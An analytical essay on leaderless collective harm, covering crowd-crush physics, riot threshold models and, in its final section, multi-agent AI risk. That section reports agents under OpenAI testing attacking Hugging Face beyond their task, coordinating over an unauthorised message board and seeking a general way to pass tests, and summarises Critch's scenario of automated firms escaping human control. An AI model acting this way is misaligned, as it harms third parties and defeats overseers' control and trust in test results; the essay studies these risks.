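The first term on the right is the person's own effort. Here m is their mass, v is their velocity, v⁰ is the speed they want, e is the direction they want to go in, and τ is the time they take to adjust, about half a second. If an 80-kilogram man wants to walk at 1.5 metres a second but can't move, he pushes forward with 80 × 1.5 / 0.5 = 240 newtons, about the weight of 24 kilograms.

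Each neighbour adds up to three more forces. They depend on x, the distance by which two discs press into each other, which is negative if there is a gap between them:

- A exp(x/B) represents people's reluctance to get close. It is 2,000 newtons when two people just touch and about 100 newtons when they are 24 centimetres apart.
- kx is the body's resistance to being squeezed, and applies only when people touch. One centimetre of compression produces 1,200 newtons.
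- κxΔv is friction between people who slide past each other with a speed difference of Δv. With one centimetre of compression and a difference of half a metre a second, it is also 1,200 newtons, five times the man's own effort.

Walls exert the same three forces.

Individual pushes add up. If ten such people press in a line towards a closed door, each passes on the push from behind and adds 240 newtons, so the nine people behind the one at the front press on that person's back with 2,160 newtons, about the weight of 220 kilograms. None of the ten is pushing very hard, and only those near the front feel anything close to the total. In a real crowd, some of this force goes sideways.

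The model's most famous result is that "faster is slower". Helbing and colleagues simulated 200 people leaving a room through a door one metre wide. As people's desired speed rose to 1.5 metres a second, the room emptied faster. Above that speed, it emptied more slowly, because people arrived together and wedged themselves into an arch across the door. Friction held the arch in place until it broke and let a group of people through. The researchers also described a feedback loop in which delay makes people impatient, so they push harder and cause more delay.

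### What later experiments found

Helbing and colleagues had no suitable data from real escapes to test their model. Haghani and Ronchi (2023) reviewed the later evidence in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*. Some experiments confirmed that faster is slower, and others contradicted it. In one of the latter, participants told to leave forcefully but without aggression got out considerably faster than those who left calmly. Experimental results were also mixed for the model's prediction that a column placed off-centre in front of an exit speeds up the flow.

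Haghani and Ronchi suggest that people who push non-aggressively may never reach the point where more effort slows them down. The effect could still exist at higher forces, which experimenters can't safely ask volunteers to produce. The reviewers also point out that the model's social forces have no directly measurable physical counterpart, which makes the model hard to match to an experiment.

They are more critical of the word "panic", which appears 37 times in the original paper. One study it cites, by Norris Johnson, examined deaths outside a rock concert and found that panic had not caused them. Most of the competition in the crowd came from people trying to escape the crush. Experiments and studies of real emergencies give little support to the idea that people in mortal danger turn on each other. The part of the model that matters most for crushes, the addition of contact forces, doesn't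 depend on panic.

### Oscillations in a packed square

Physicists rarely get to film a dangerously dense crowd, and they can hardly arrange one. In *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*, Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) studied one that forms at the same hour every year. On 6 July, more than 5,000 people pack into a square about 50 metres long and 20 wide in Pamplona, Spain, for the opening of the San Fermín festival. The researchers filmed from balconies in 2019, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

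The average density rose steadily to nearly six people per square metre, with up to nine in places. The crowd's movement changed abruptly about half an hour before the opening, when the density passed 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre. Groups of hundreds of people, which can weigh more than ten tonnes, began to drift together in slow loops of about 18 seconds each. No music or signal set this rhythm, and clockwise and anticlockwise loops were equally common.

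The researchers explain the change without assuming anything about what people think. If inertia is negligible, the crowd's velocity v satisfies

γv = p − ku,

where γ is the drag, p is the push of people's feet against the ground, k is the stiffness of the packed crowd and the walls around it, and u is how far the crowd has moved from its resting position. When the crowd moves, people step to keep their balance, and their steps push it further the same way. In the model, p moves towards βv at a rate γₚ. The crowd stays still as long as

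β < γ + k/γₚ.

When β is larger than this, even the smallest movement grows, as a microphone's howl does when its loop factor exceeds 1. The push also keeps turning away from the direction of travel, which bends the motion into a loop. *When legs and bodies synchronize* (2026), a later simulation, likewise produced crowds that circled about once every 12 seconds, from little more than the link between people's legs and bodies.

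Gu and colleagues found the same loops in two clips of the Love Parade crowd, at a density of about eight people per square metre. Earlier researchers had called such movements "crowd turbulence", but the loops were regular. The Love Parade evidence is rougher than the Pamplona measurements, because the team estimated the density from one image and could not correct the footage for perspective.

Gu and Guiselin, two of the researchers, propose in *The movements of a crowd are not chaotic but predictable* that software could monitor surveillance video for these oscillations and warn the organisers. In Duisburg, the waves were visible from about 16:35 and many people had fallen by 16:48, so a warning at the first waves would have given the organisers perhaps 13 minutes to respond. But the same alarm would have gone off every year at the Pamplona ceremony, which is over a century old and where,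 according to Physics Today's *dense crowds follow their own rules*, nobody has ever reported a serious injury. Density and oscillation make a crush possible, but whether people die depends on other conditions. Gu and Guiselin suggest that Pamplona is safer because the event is short and people know what to expect.

### From small decisions to 21 deaths

Helbing and Mukerji reconstructed the Love Parade disaster from official documents and hundreds of videos. The festival took place on 24 July 2010 in a former freight yard between a motorway and railway tracks. Visitors had to enter and leave by the same tunnel. The main ramp led from the middle of the tunnel up to the festival ground. The ramp was 26 metres wide, but fences narrowed it to 10.59 metres at one point.

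The event opened about an hour late because a bulldozer was still levelling the ground, and long queues formed outside. In the afternoon, lorries carrying music drove slowly past the top of the ramp. The organisers had expected the lorries to draw people onto the ground, but new arrivals stopped there and blocked the way for those behind. The crowd manager asked the police for help. The police were changing shifts, mobile phones were failing, and the ramp had no working loudspeakers.

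Between 15:50 and 16:01, the police formed three cordons, one on each side of the tunnel and one halfway up the ramp. They meant to hold people back for about ten minutes while the jam at the top cleared. But many visitors wanted to leave, and the cordon on the ramp stopped them too. The crowds behind the two tunnel cordons grew until the police had to give way, at about 16:15 and 16:20. People poured in from both sides towards the ramp, where the third cordon held until 16:24. Arriving and departing visitors were now blocking each other.

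A narrow staircase at the side looked like the only way out. People climbed it, and others climbed a pole and the roof of a container. Officials may have mistaken this escape for an attempt to storm the festival. At 16:31 someone opened a fence for an emergency vehicle, and hundreds more people came through the gap. By 16:48 a large group had fallen between the tunnel and the staircase. The first reports of deaths came at 17:02. More than 500 people were injured, although the festival ground was never overcrowded and over 3,000 police officers were on duty.

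### What people at the back can't see

In a dense crowd, pressure from the back reaches the front, but people at the back learn almost nothing about what is happening there. Those at the front can't turn round, and nobody hears them over the noise. At 17:05, when people had already died on the ramp, a video showed some of those in the tunnel behind them apparently dancing. They had no way of knowing about the deaths, so their behaviour was not a sign of indifference.

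When a queue stands still for a long time, people tend to move slightly closer together, so the crowd becomes denser without anyone deciding to push. If 50 rows each close a gap of two centimetres, the last row moves forward by a metre. People there can mistake this for progress, although nobody at the front has moved.

Many of the people who add to a crush cannot see the harm it does, so even a considerate person has no reason to stop. In a market, by contrast, a seller sees the price fall, and in a bank run a depositor may see the queue. How coherent the people in a crush are matters little, because someone who is drunk and keeps changing their mind passes on a push just as well as someone who knows exactly where they are going. Their intentions matter earlier, when they decide whether to come and which way to walk.

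The people who might have had a wider view didn't have one either. In an interview at 16:47, the festival's organiser still called the event a success, and the city's operations room repeated this at 17:15.

### Whether anyone is to blame

After the Itaewon disaster, South Korea's interior minister, Lee Sang-min, proposed that the government say "the dead" instead of "victims", arguing that the accident had no perpetrator. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *이태원 참사 후 첫 회의서 “유흥 즐기다 난 사고”라 한 윤석열* reports testimony that he worried about the state's liability. He was right that nobody in the alley meant to kill anyone, but investigators found considerable fault outside the crowd.

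Police investigators published their conclusions on the Itaewon crush in January 2023. According to Segye Ilbo's *이태원 참사 ‘윗선’ 수사 못해 ‘반쪽’ 결론*, they found that people had been losing control of their own movement since about 9 p.m. The first fall happened at 10:15:24 p.m., and the people behind fell in four waves over the next 15 seconds or so. An engineer estimated that there were 6 to 10 people per square metre and that the average force on them was 2,200 to 5,500 newtons. In the social force model, 9 to 23 people would exert that much force if each pushed with 240 newtons. The investigators blamed overlapping negligence by the police, the district office, the fire service and the underground railway, and named 24 suspects. They cleared the most senior officials or dropped their inquiries into them, partly because they found no specific legal duty that these officials had broken.

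A special commission is still investigating. The Korea Times' *Special panel seeks to question ex-President Yoon over 2022 crowd crush* (2026) summarises its interim findings. The police received 11 reports of dangerous crowding before the disaster and sent nobody in response. They had stationed 120 officers in the area, but none were specialists in crowd control. OhmyNews' *이태원 참사 특조위, 12월 중 윤석열·이상민 대면 조사 추진한다* adds that 49 of the officers were detectives on drug duty, and quotes a commissioner who said that no single misjudgement or agency could explain the disaster.

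Helbing and Mukerji came to a similar view of Duisburg, where they think many small problems made each other worse. They concede that mistakes are easier to see afterwards. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster will nearly always find problems such as late permits and broken radios, and would probably find them at many festivals where nobody died. This makes it hard to say which failures were decisive or to convict anyone. A German court tried ten city officials and employees of the organiser, but the trial ended in 2020 without a verdict.

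Some of the danger was visible in advance, however. The organisers' own plan expected 145,000 people an hour on the main route between five and six o'clock. The crowd-safety expert Keith Still calculated in 2011 that the fenced ramp could safely carry

10.59 metres × 82 people per metre per minute × 60 minutes ≈ 52,100 people an hour.

Even without the fences, the same formula gives only about 128,000. The plan also included a side ramp, which hardly anyone used. Helbing and Mukerji doubt that the narrow point itself caused the deaths, since actual numbers were well below the forecast and no queue formed there until the police stopped the flow. But anyone who had done this sum before the festival would have known that its safety depended on the organisers having a reliable way to keep people off the ramp. No planner steered the crowd towards the crush, but the organisers could have made it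 much less likely.

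## Riots and mass violence without a leader

People near a riot can usually choose whether to take part, unlike people trapped in a crush, and they can see how many others have already joined. This makes a riot more like a bank run, except that people differ widely in how many others must join before they do.

### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), gives the standard model of this process. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. Someone who is furious and has little to lose has a low threshold, while someone with a good job and a clean record has a high one. Granovetter assumes that people sensibly weigh what they stand to gain and lose, so the threshold is the point at which joining becomes worthwhile. Many people reach it only in a large riot, where the risk of arrest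 is smaller.

In "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), Mark Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins, so the riot ends there. Newspapers would describe a violent mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ by only one point in one person's threshold.

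To state the rule generally, let F(r) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is r or less. If a share r(t) is rioting now, everyone with a threshold up to r(t) will be rioting in the next round, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The riot stops growing when it reaches a share r for which r = F(r). If a few more people then join, raising the share by a small amount ε, the share in the next round is about F′(r) × ε above r. The increase grows from round to round only if the slope F′(r) is above 1, as with the microphone's loop factor. The slope depends on how many people have thresholds close to r. With thresholds from 0 to 99, each new rioter brings in exactly one more, so a single gap in the thresholds stops the process.

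Evenly spaced thresholds are unrealistic, but sudden jumps also occur when thresholds follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. Granovetter kept the average threshold at 25 and varied the spread. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the final number of rioters grows gradually to about six, and just beyond that it jumps to nearly the whole crowd of 100. The average person is no keener to riot in a crowd with the slightly wider spread, but it has a few more people with thresholds low enough to get a riot going.

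Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter calculates that if crowds of 100 gathered at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, about half would produce one rioter or none. One crowd might riot and another stay calm a week later, even if the city and the provocation were the same. Friendships can affect the outcome too. Someone with a threshold of 50 per cent stays out when 48 people in a crowd of 100 are rioting. But if he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those friends are rioting, and he gives each friend double weight, he perceives 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins.

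Real people are less exact than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave each person a probability of rioting in each round,

1 / (1 + eᵐ⁽ᵀ⁻ᴸ⁾),

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage already rioting and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds. With m = 0.2, each of the two people with threshold 2 in Granovetter's altered crowd has a 45 per cent chance of joining a lone rioter, so the gap is no longer much of an obstacle. Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness made the outcome for the group more predictable, and that it could start a riot in a group where nobody was willing to go first.

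One person acting out of character may be enough to start a riot in a crowd close to its tipping point, whereas a bank with calm depositors can survive dozens of mistaken withdrawals.

### Hidden preferences

People may also conceal what they want. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) uses this to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. People who dislike a government may support it in public because it punishes its opponents, but pretending is psychologically uncomfortable, and each of them changes sides once enough others have.

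In a simple linear version of his model, a person switches when the share of people who publicly support the opposition, S, satisfies

S > ½ − c(x − ½).

Here x is the person's private support for the opposition, from 0 to 1, and c is how much they value honesty compared with being on the popular side. If c is 0.8, even someone who completely favours the opposition won't support it openly until more than 10 per cent of people do. If everyone in a country were like this, the government would seem to have everyone's support, but an incident that brought 11 per cent of them onto the streets would bring out the rest.

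Kuran's main case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Kuran later made a similar argument about the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*. A revolution would come as a surprise if people had been hiding their views, but also if many of them had changed their minds quickly, and it is hard to tell afterwards which happened.

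The Iranian revolution also had a leader who wanted the Shah to fall and worked towards it. Kuran's model allows for such leaders, whom it treats as people unusually good at noticing and exposing a government's weakness. It also assumes an organised core of opponents around which a larger movement can form.

### Contagion in France and England

On 27 October 2005, two teenagers died in an electricity substation in Clichy-sous-Bois, a poor suburb of Paris, while trying to escape the police. Rioting began there and spread across France for three weeks, with no leaders or political demands. *Epidemiological modelling of the 2005 French riots* (Bonnasse-Gahot, Berestycki and colleagues, 2018) used daily police reports from 44 days. It counted each incident as one event, whether five cars were burnt or stones were thrown at firefighters. The data had 6,877 entries from 853 municipalities.

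They adapted a standard model of infectious disease. At a single place, the number of riot events a day, λ, and the remaining pool of possible events, σ, follow

dλ/dt = βσλ − ωλ and dσ/dt = −βσλ.

The first term is recruitment, which depends on the rioting already under way and on the people still available to join. The second is the rate at which people stop, whether through arrest, fear or tiredness. A riot grows only if

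R₀ = βσ₀/ω

is greater than 1, where σ₀ is the pool at the start. If people riot for four days on average and each of them recruits one more every two days at first, R₀ is 2. *The anatomy of the 2019 Chilean social unrest* (2020) derives the same condition for the riots in Chile.

Fitting this model separately to every municipality would take 4,265 parameters, which could match almost any data. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues therefore linked the municipalities and allowed only one outside shock, the deaths in Clichy-sous-Bois. They assumed that nearby rioting has more influence than distant rioting, and that the pool of potential rioters in each place is proportional to the number of men aged 16 to 24 who had left school without a diploma. The data for the Paris area contain about 20,000 daily figures, and the model closely matched the number of events and the dates of the peaks there with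 eight parameters. A version with nine parameters did the same for 93 of France's administrative departments.

The model predicted noticeable rioting in Fleury-Mérogis, for which the researchers had no police data. They then found press reports that someone had burnt down a kindergarten there. In Argenteuil, rioting began earlier than the model predicted. Two days before the deaths, the interior minister had made a speech there that many residents found insulting.

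A good fit doesn't by itself prove contagion, because television could have set off riots in every poor suburb separately. But then the riots should have peaked everywhere at about the same time. Instead the peaks moved outwards from Clichy-sous-Bois over several days, although media reports seem to show that the rioters stayed in their own neighbourhoods. When the researchers removed the effect of distance, the model no longer produced a wave. However, they chose the group of young men because it fitted better than other groups, and they tested the model mostly on the data they had used to fit it, so its results were not forecasts.

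In England, the riots of August 2011 began after police shot Mark Duggan in Tottenham, north London. *Anarchy in the UK* (Kawalerowicz and Biggs, 2015) matched the home addresses of 1,620 people charged with rioting to 25,022 London neighbourhoods of about 300 residents each. Rioters came disproportionately from poor and ethnically mixed neighbourhoods, from areas with few charities, and from boroughs where residents had already said in surveys that the police were disrespectful. These findings suggest where people with low thresholds for joining a riot lived, but they cover only rioters whom the police caught.

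Unlike the French rioters, many in London travelled to riot. Davies, Fry and colleagues (2013) therefore included the distance to a target and the deterrent effect of police, as well as contagion, in *A mathematical model of the London riots and their policing*. They claim only that their model can reproduce the general pattern of the disorder, a weaker result than the French one.

### What nobody has measured

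None of these studies measured individuals' thresholds, and the French model leaves them out by treating all potential rioters in a place as alike. The model supports the idea that riots spread because people respond to other rioters, but not Granovetter's more specific claim that small differences between individuals determine how large a riot becomes.

A person's threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins, is hard to observe because it shows only when he acts. Someone who joins after 40 others might have joined after 25 if he had arrived earlier. If he never joins, either the riot stayed below his threshold or he would not have joined a riot of any size. Asking people afterwards is unreliable, and thresholds from one riot may not apply to the next because they depend on the grievance and the number of police.

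The closest thing to a direct test that Granovetter could cite was a 1977 study of contraception by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from the order of adoption in 18 villages and predicted the outcome in the other five. His method predicted much better than ordinary statistics when women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse otherwise. But some of those characteristics could only have been recorded after the women had decided. *Understanding street protests* still describes quantitative research on protests as at an early stage.

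### Imitation, fear and impunity

A person can be peaceful one day and join a lynch mob the next without any change of character. Granovetter suggests that members of such mobs were already willing to take part if enough others did. People can also join in without approving of what the group is doing. He cites interviews by the sociologist David Matza with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think stealing cars was right or particularly want to do it. Each went along because refusing would have lost him the others' respect. Because none of them could say so, each had reason to think that the rest were keen.

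Fear can also lead to mass violence without a leader. In violence between ethnic or religious groups, a rumour that the other side is about to attack can make striking first seem like self-defence. If the other side hears of the preparations, it has a reason to prepare too, so the rumour helps to cause the attack it warned of. People may also fear their own side, because those who refuse to take part or who hide a neighbour can become targets.

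The effect of impunity is easier to calculate. Suppose that the police can arrest A people in a night, that an arrest costs a person c and that rioting is worth b to them. Among n rioters, each has a chance of arrest of A/n, so joining is worthwhile when

n > Ac/b.

If the police can make 20 arrests and a person would lose 15 times as much from being arrested as they would gain from rioting, that person joins once there are more than 300 rioters. If the police stay in their stations and make no arrests, there is no threshold. The calculation depends on the number of rioters rather than their share of the population. Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues found the same in France, where a version of their model based on shares fitted much worse.

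Kawalerowicz and Biggs quote a schoolgirl who was reluctant to join the London riots until she saw that everyone was taking part and "no one is getting caught at the time". She was right about that night, but the police eventually arrested more than 3,000 people in London. The growth of a riot depends on the risk that people perceive while it is happening.

Lynch mobs in the American South were rarely punished. The Tuskegee Institute recorded 4,743 lynchings in the United States between 1882 and 1968, and nearly three-quarters of the victims were Black. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a civil-rights organisation, only about 1 per cent of lynchings after 1900 led to a criminal conviction. Sheriffs often handed prisoners over or stayed away, and some newspapers announced the time and place beforehand. Nobody directed the lynchings as a whole, but they had the authorities' tolerance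 in common.

The French riots spread from place to place, but Stewart Tolnay, Glenn Deane and E. M. Beck found in 1996 that a county was less likely to have lynchings if there had been many nearby. Their explanation is that violence in one county also terrorised Black people in the next, so white residents there saw less need for it.

### Who stands behind a riot

Governments often blame riots on hidden agitators, while their critics often blame officials. After riots in dozens of American cities in 1967, a national commission led by Otto Kerner looked for a conspiracy. It found that some militants had encouraged the riots, but it found no evidence that any organisation had planned or directed them. The 2011 riots in England also had no overall leader, although *Uncovering dynamic textual topics that explain crime* notes that some people used social media to call for rioting and arrange gatherings.

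The political scientist Paul Brass, who spent decades studying the city of Aligarh, argued instead that riots between Hindus and Muslims in India are organised through what he called "institutionalised riot systems". In his account, some people keep communal tension alive between riots, others turn a private quarrel or a procession into a conflict between communities, and local politicians and criminals can recruit a crowd when a riot would be useful, typically before an election. He also argued that calling the violence spontaneous afterwards protects those who arranged it.

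In *Votes and Violence* (2004), Steven Wilkinson argued that Indian state governments, which control the police, use them to stop riots when they need minority votes or the support of parties that rely on those votes. He compared states over several decades and found fewer riots where party competition made Muslim voters more valuable. His argument explains why riots continue better than it explains why they start. A government that fails to act allows a riot to continue, but it may not have planned it.

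In 2002, a train fire in Gujarat killed 59 people, mostly Hindu pilgrims and activists. Mobs then killed at least a thousand people, mainly Muslims. Raheel Dhattiwala and Michael Biggs compared 216 towns and rural areas and found that killings were most likely where the ruling party, the BJP, faced the closest electoral competition. Spontaneous anger would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show who gave orders. In 2022 India's Supreme Court upheld an investigation's finding that there were no grounds to prosecute Narendra Modi, the state's chief minister during the riots, for a wider conspiracy.

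The evidence on organisers is compatible with Granovetter's model. An organiser who pays ten men to start a fight adds the low-threshold people the crowd may lack. A politician who keeps the police away lowers everyone else's threshold. Neither needs to control the crowd after that, and most people in it may not know of any plan.

### Rwanda, 1994

The genocide of the Tutsi in Rwanda combined mass participation and state direction on a far larger scale. It began after unknown attackers shot down the president's plane on 6 April 1994. Hardliners took over the government, soldiers and militias began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu politicians, and local officials summoned Hutu men to patrols and roadblocks.

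Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators for *The Order of Genocide* (2006) and estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide. Most of his interviewees were ordinary farmers. They mentioned fear of the advancing Tutsi-led rebels and pressure from other Hutu more often than long-standing hatred of their neighbours. Prisoners have reasons to play down hatred, but other witnesses also described groups going from house to house to demand that men join.

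Events in the southern prefecture of Butare show how much the state mattered. Its prefect, the only Tutsi prefect in the country, opposed the violence, and there was little large-scale killing in most of the area for nearly two weeks. The government then dismissed him, the interim president gave a speech there urging people to "work", and massacres followed within days. But a planner can start late and improvise. Straus doubts that the leaders had prepared the whole genocide long in advance, and thinks they escalated as they were losing the war. The international tribunal for Rwanda convicted several senior figures of genocide but did not find it proven that the army officer Théoneste Bagosora and his co-defendants had conspired to commit it before 7 April.

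During the Rwandan genocide, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill. In a 2014 study, David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated the effect of the broadcasts by comparing villages that could receive the signal with villages where hills blocked it. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10 per cent of participation in the violence, to the broadcasts. For militia violence, the effect on neighbouring villages was larger than the direct effect, which suggests that participation spread from one village to the next.

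Straus had argued in 2007 that radio was a minor cause. Much of the violence began outside the areas with good reception, and most of the perpetrators he interviewed said that other people had recruited them face to face. Gordon Danning objected in 2018 that a map of reception doesn't show who was listening, because many households had no radio. Even if Yanagizawa-Drott is right, nine-tenths of the participation had other causes, so RTLM seems to have accelerated a campaign that officials and militias were already carrying out.

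### Death tolls

Most riots kill few people or none. A US Senate subcommittee counted 83 deaths in 75 disorders in 1967, with more than four-fifths of the deaths in Newark and Detroit. Police officers and soldiers caused most of the 43 deaths in Detroit. Wilkinson and Ashutosh Varshney used newspaper reports to compile a dataset of about 1,200 Hindu–Muslim riots in India between 1950 and 1995. It records some 7,000 deaths, or about six per riot, and includes riots that had organisers.

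The tolls below are official counts or ranges of published estimates. The larger ones are much less certain, because nobody counted the bodies at the time and the estimates often depend on old censuses.

| Event | Deaths | Evidence of organisation |
|---|---|---|
| England, 2011 | 5 | Scattered calls to gather |
| Detroit, 1967 | 43 | None found |
| Kenya, after the 2007 election | about 1,100 | Spontaneous in some places, planned in others |
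| Gujarat, 2002 | 1,000 to 2,000 | Local organisers; role of the state government disputed |
| Delhi, anti-Sikh violence, 1984 | about 2,700 | Local politicians led mobs |
| Partition of India, 1947 | 200,000 to 2 million | Many armed groups, no central direction |
| Indonesia, 1965–66 | 500,000 to 1 million | Army, with local militias |
| Rwanda, 1994 | 500,000 to over 1 million | Interim government, army and militias |

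Detroit's riot lasted about five days and killed around nine people a day. The Rwandan genocide lasted about 100 days and, on the lowest estimate in the table, killed around 5,000 people a day, nearly 600 times Detroit's rate. Organisers can bring weapons and transport, tell people whom to attack, and stop the police from intervening. They can also keep the killing going after people would otherwise have gone home.

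The largest datasets cannot show whether organisation causes high death tolls, because they exclude leaderless killing, however many people die in it. Barbara Harff's list of genocides and political mass murders since the Second World War, which covers an estimated 12 to 22 million deaths, includes only killings that a government or another authority promoted or allowed. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts attacks on civilians as "one-sided violence" only if a government or a formally organised group carried them out.

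The partition of India comes closest to a case of mass violence with a very large death toll and no organisers. As British rule ended in 1947, Hindus, Sikhs and Muslims attacked each other across Punjab and Bengal. No single authority directed the killing, and each massacre gave the other side a reason for revenge. But armed bands, often including former soldiers, did much of the killing. Saumitra Jha and Steven Wilkinson found that minorities suffered more ethnic cleansing in districts whose veterans had seen more combat in the Second World War, probably because those men had learned to organise.

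Partition shows that violence can kill hundreds of thousands of people without a central planner, but it doesn't show that this can happen without local planners. I know of no well-documented case in which a crowd with no organisers at any level killed even ten thousand people. Many people can join in violence without sharing a plan, but the deadliest violence has usually required someone to organise at least part of it.

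## Feedback and imitation in groups of AI agents

AI agents increasingly work in groups and read each other's writing, so when one agent misbehaves, others can copy it. Competition between firms or countries can also do harm if each hands more control to AI because its rivals do.

### Critch's web of automated firms

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) argues that a harmful process can continue regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch gives the everyday example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member.

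His main story, the "production web", begins with software that advises managers. It works so well that firms let it run whole departments, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms begin to trade mostly with each other, too fast for people to follow. They sell plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they do harm, and even their own boards can't tell whether the firms still serve human interests. By the time people are sure they don't, the firms are too well defended and too useful to switch off. They gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until humanity dies out.

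In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate too, and countries with strict rules either relax them or fall behind. Every version ends the same way, because a competitor overtakes any firm or country that holds back. Correcting one firm's AI would therefore achieve little. Critch wants people to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each system safer.

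In the discussion that followed, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why firms would behave like this if their AI did what the owners wanted. He argued that a firm with such an AI would also automate and produce as much as it could, but would pass the proceeds to its shareholders. If oxygen ran short, the AI would work to secure enough for the shareholders to breathe. Christiano concluded that the AI in the story is misaligned in the ordinary way, and that the most direct remedy is to align each system with its user.

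He also thought that competition was too weak to make owners give up what they value. Suppose that the average investor saves 99 per cent of their income, while another saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the second investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the loss is even smaller, because the share is multiplied by

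10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 0.69.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, an automated chief executive consults its board often at first. Rivals that consult less act faster, so the board tells the program to consult less too. The program may warn that it will then serve the board less well, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like all the firms to slow down, but the boards fail to agree to do so. Christiano replied that a program that keeps its owners content day to day while drifting from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

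Carl Shulman, another researcher, added that only a few governments would have to agree, and that honest AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that they were about to die. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that rival cultures would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century.

The two men disagree partly about words, since both think the AI ends up failing its owners. They also disagree about whether the owners would act while each loss of control was still small. Christiano's calculation suggests that owners would lose little by acting, but it describes slow growth through saving, so it is of little use for judging a market in which a firm that waits a day for its board loses the contract. Either way, every firm in the story could be perfectly coherent, so the story is about groups without an aim, not incoherent AI.

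### How groups of agents fail

Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Agents with the same goals may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. The report also names seven conditions that make failure more likely:

- Some agents have information that others lack.
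- The network between agents lets small changes spread widely.
- Selection favours harmful behaviour.
- Agents' reactions to each other form feedback loops.
- Agents can't make promises that others trust.
- A group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members had.
- Attackers exploit the links between systems.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) call a population of agents an "unruly swarm" if aligning each agent separately doesn't make the group's behaviour predictable. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many captains will turn back next time. They want as much investment in the rules and incentives of shared environments as in training individual models, because some agents will always be badly aligned.

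Groups of agents can also settle on common behaviour without instructions or central control. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), with groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. They repeatedly paired agents at random and asked both to pick a name from a list. The agents gained points if they chose the same name and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know that it belonged to a larger group. Even so, the groups converged on a single name.

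The mechanism is positive feedback, with each successful match making the same choice more likely in the next round. Groups also favoured certain names even when the agents showed no preference in individual tests, so testing one agent would not have revealed the group's bias. A few agents that always gave a different name could sometimes switch the whole group to it. A shared name is harmless, but the same process could establish a harmful convention.

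### How participation spread in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of how many agents took part. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

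OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. More than 50 were taking part within a few hours of the first message, on the evening of 8 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 had joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board in the peak period, over 90 per cent joined quickly. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

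The 90 per cent figure covers only agents that were already using a message board OpenAI hadn't authorised, so it doesn't mean that nearly any agent would have joined. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6 per cent of those launched, and many of the rest may never have found it.

### A tipping crowd or a shared project

Hundreds of agents left other work within hours to join the attack, and those that reached the board late joined almost at once. This rapid growth resembles a riot in Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person joins once enough others have, so each new participant can draw in more. But the rush began after one agent posted a promising result and another confirmed it, so each agent could have decided separately that the attack was now worth joining, regardless of how many others had joined.

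There is also good evidence that the agents shared an aim. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets were impossible to attack in the permitted way, and the agents stuck on those tasks all wanted a general method of getting a passing score. They had divided up the work before the attack began. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, to gain information for the others. Granovetter's rioters join only when they benefit from it, so his model doesn't explain these experiments.

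The agents may have been unusually ready to cooperate. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases. The investigation did not cover whether this training explains their behaviour.

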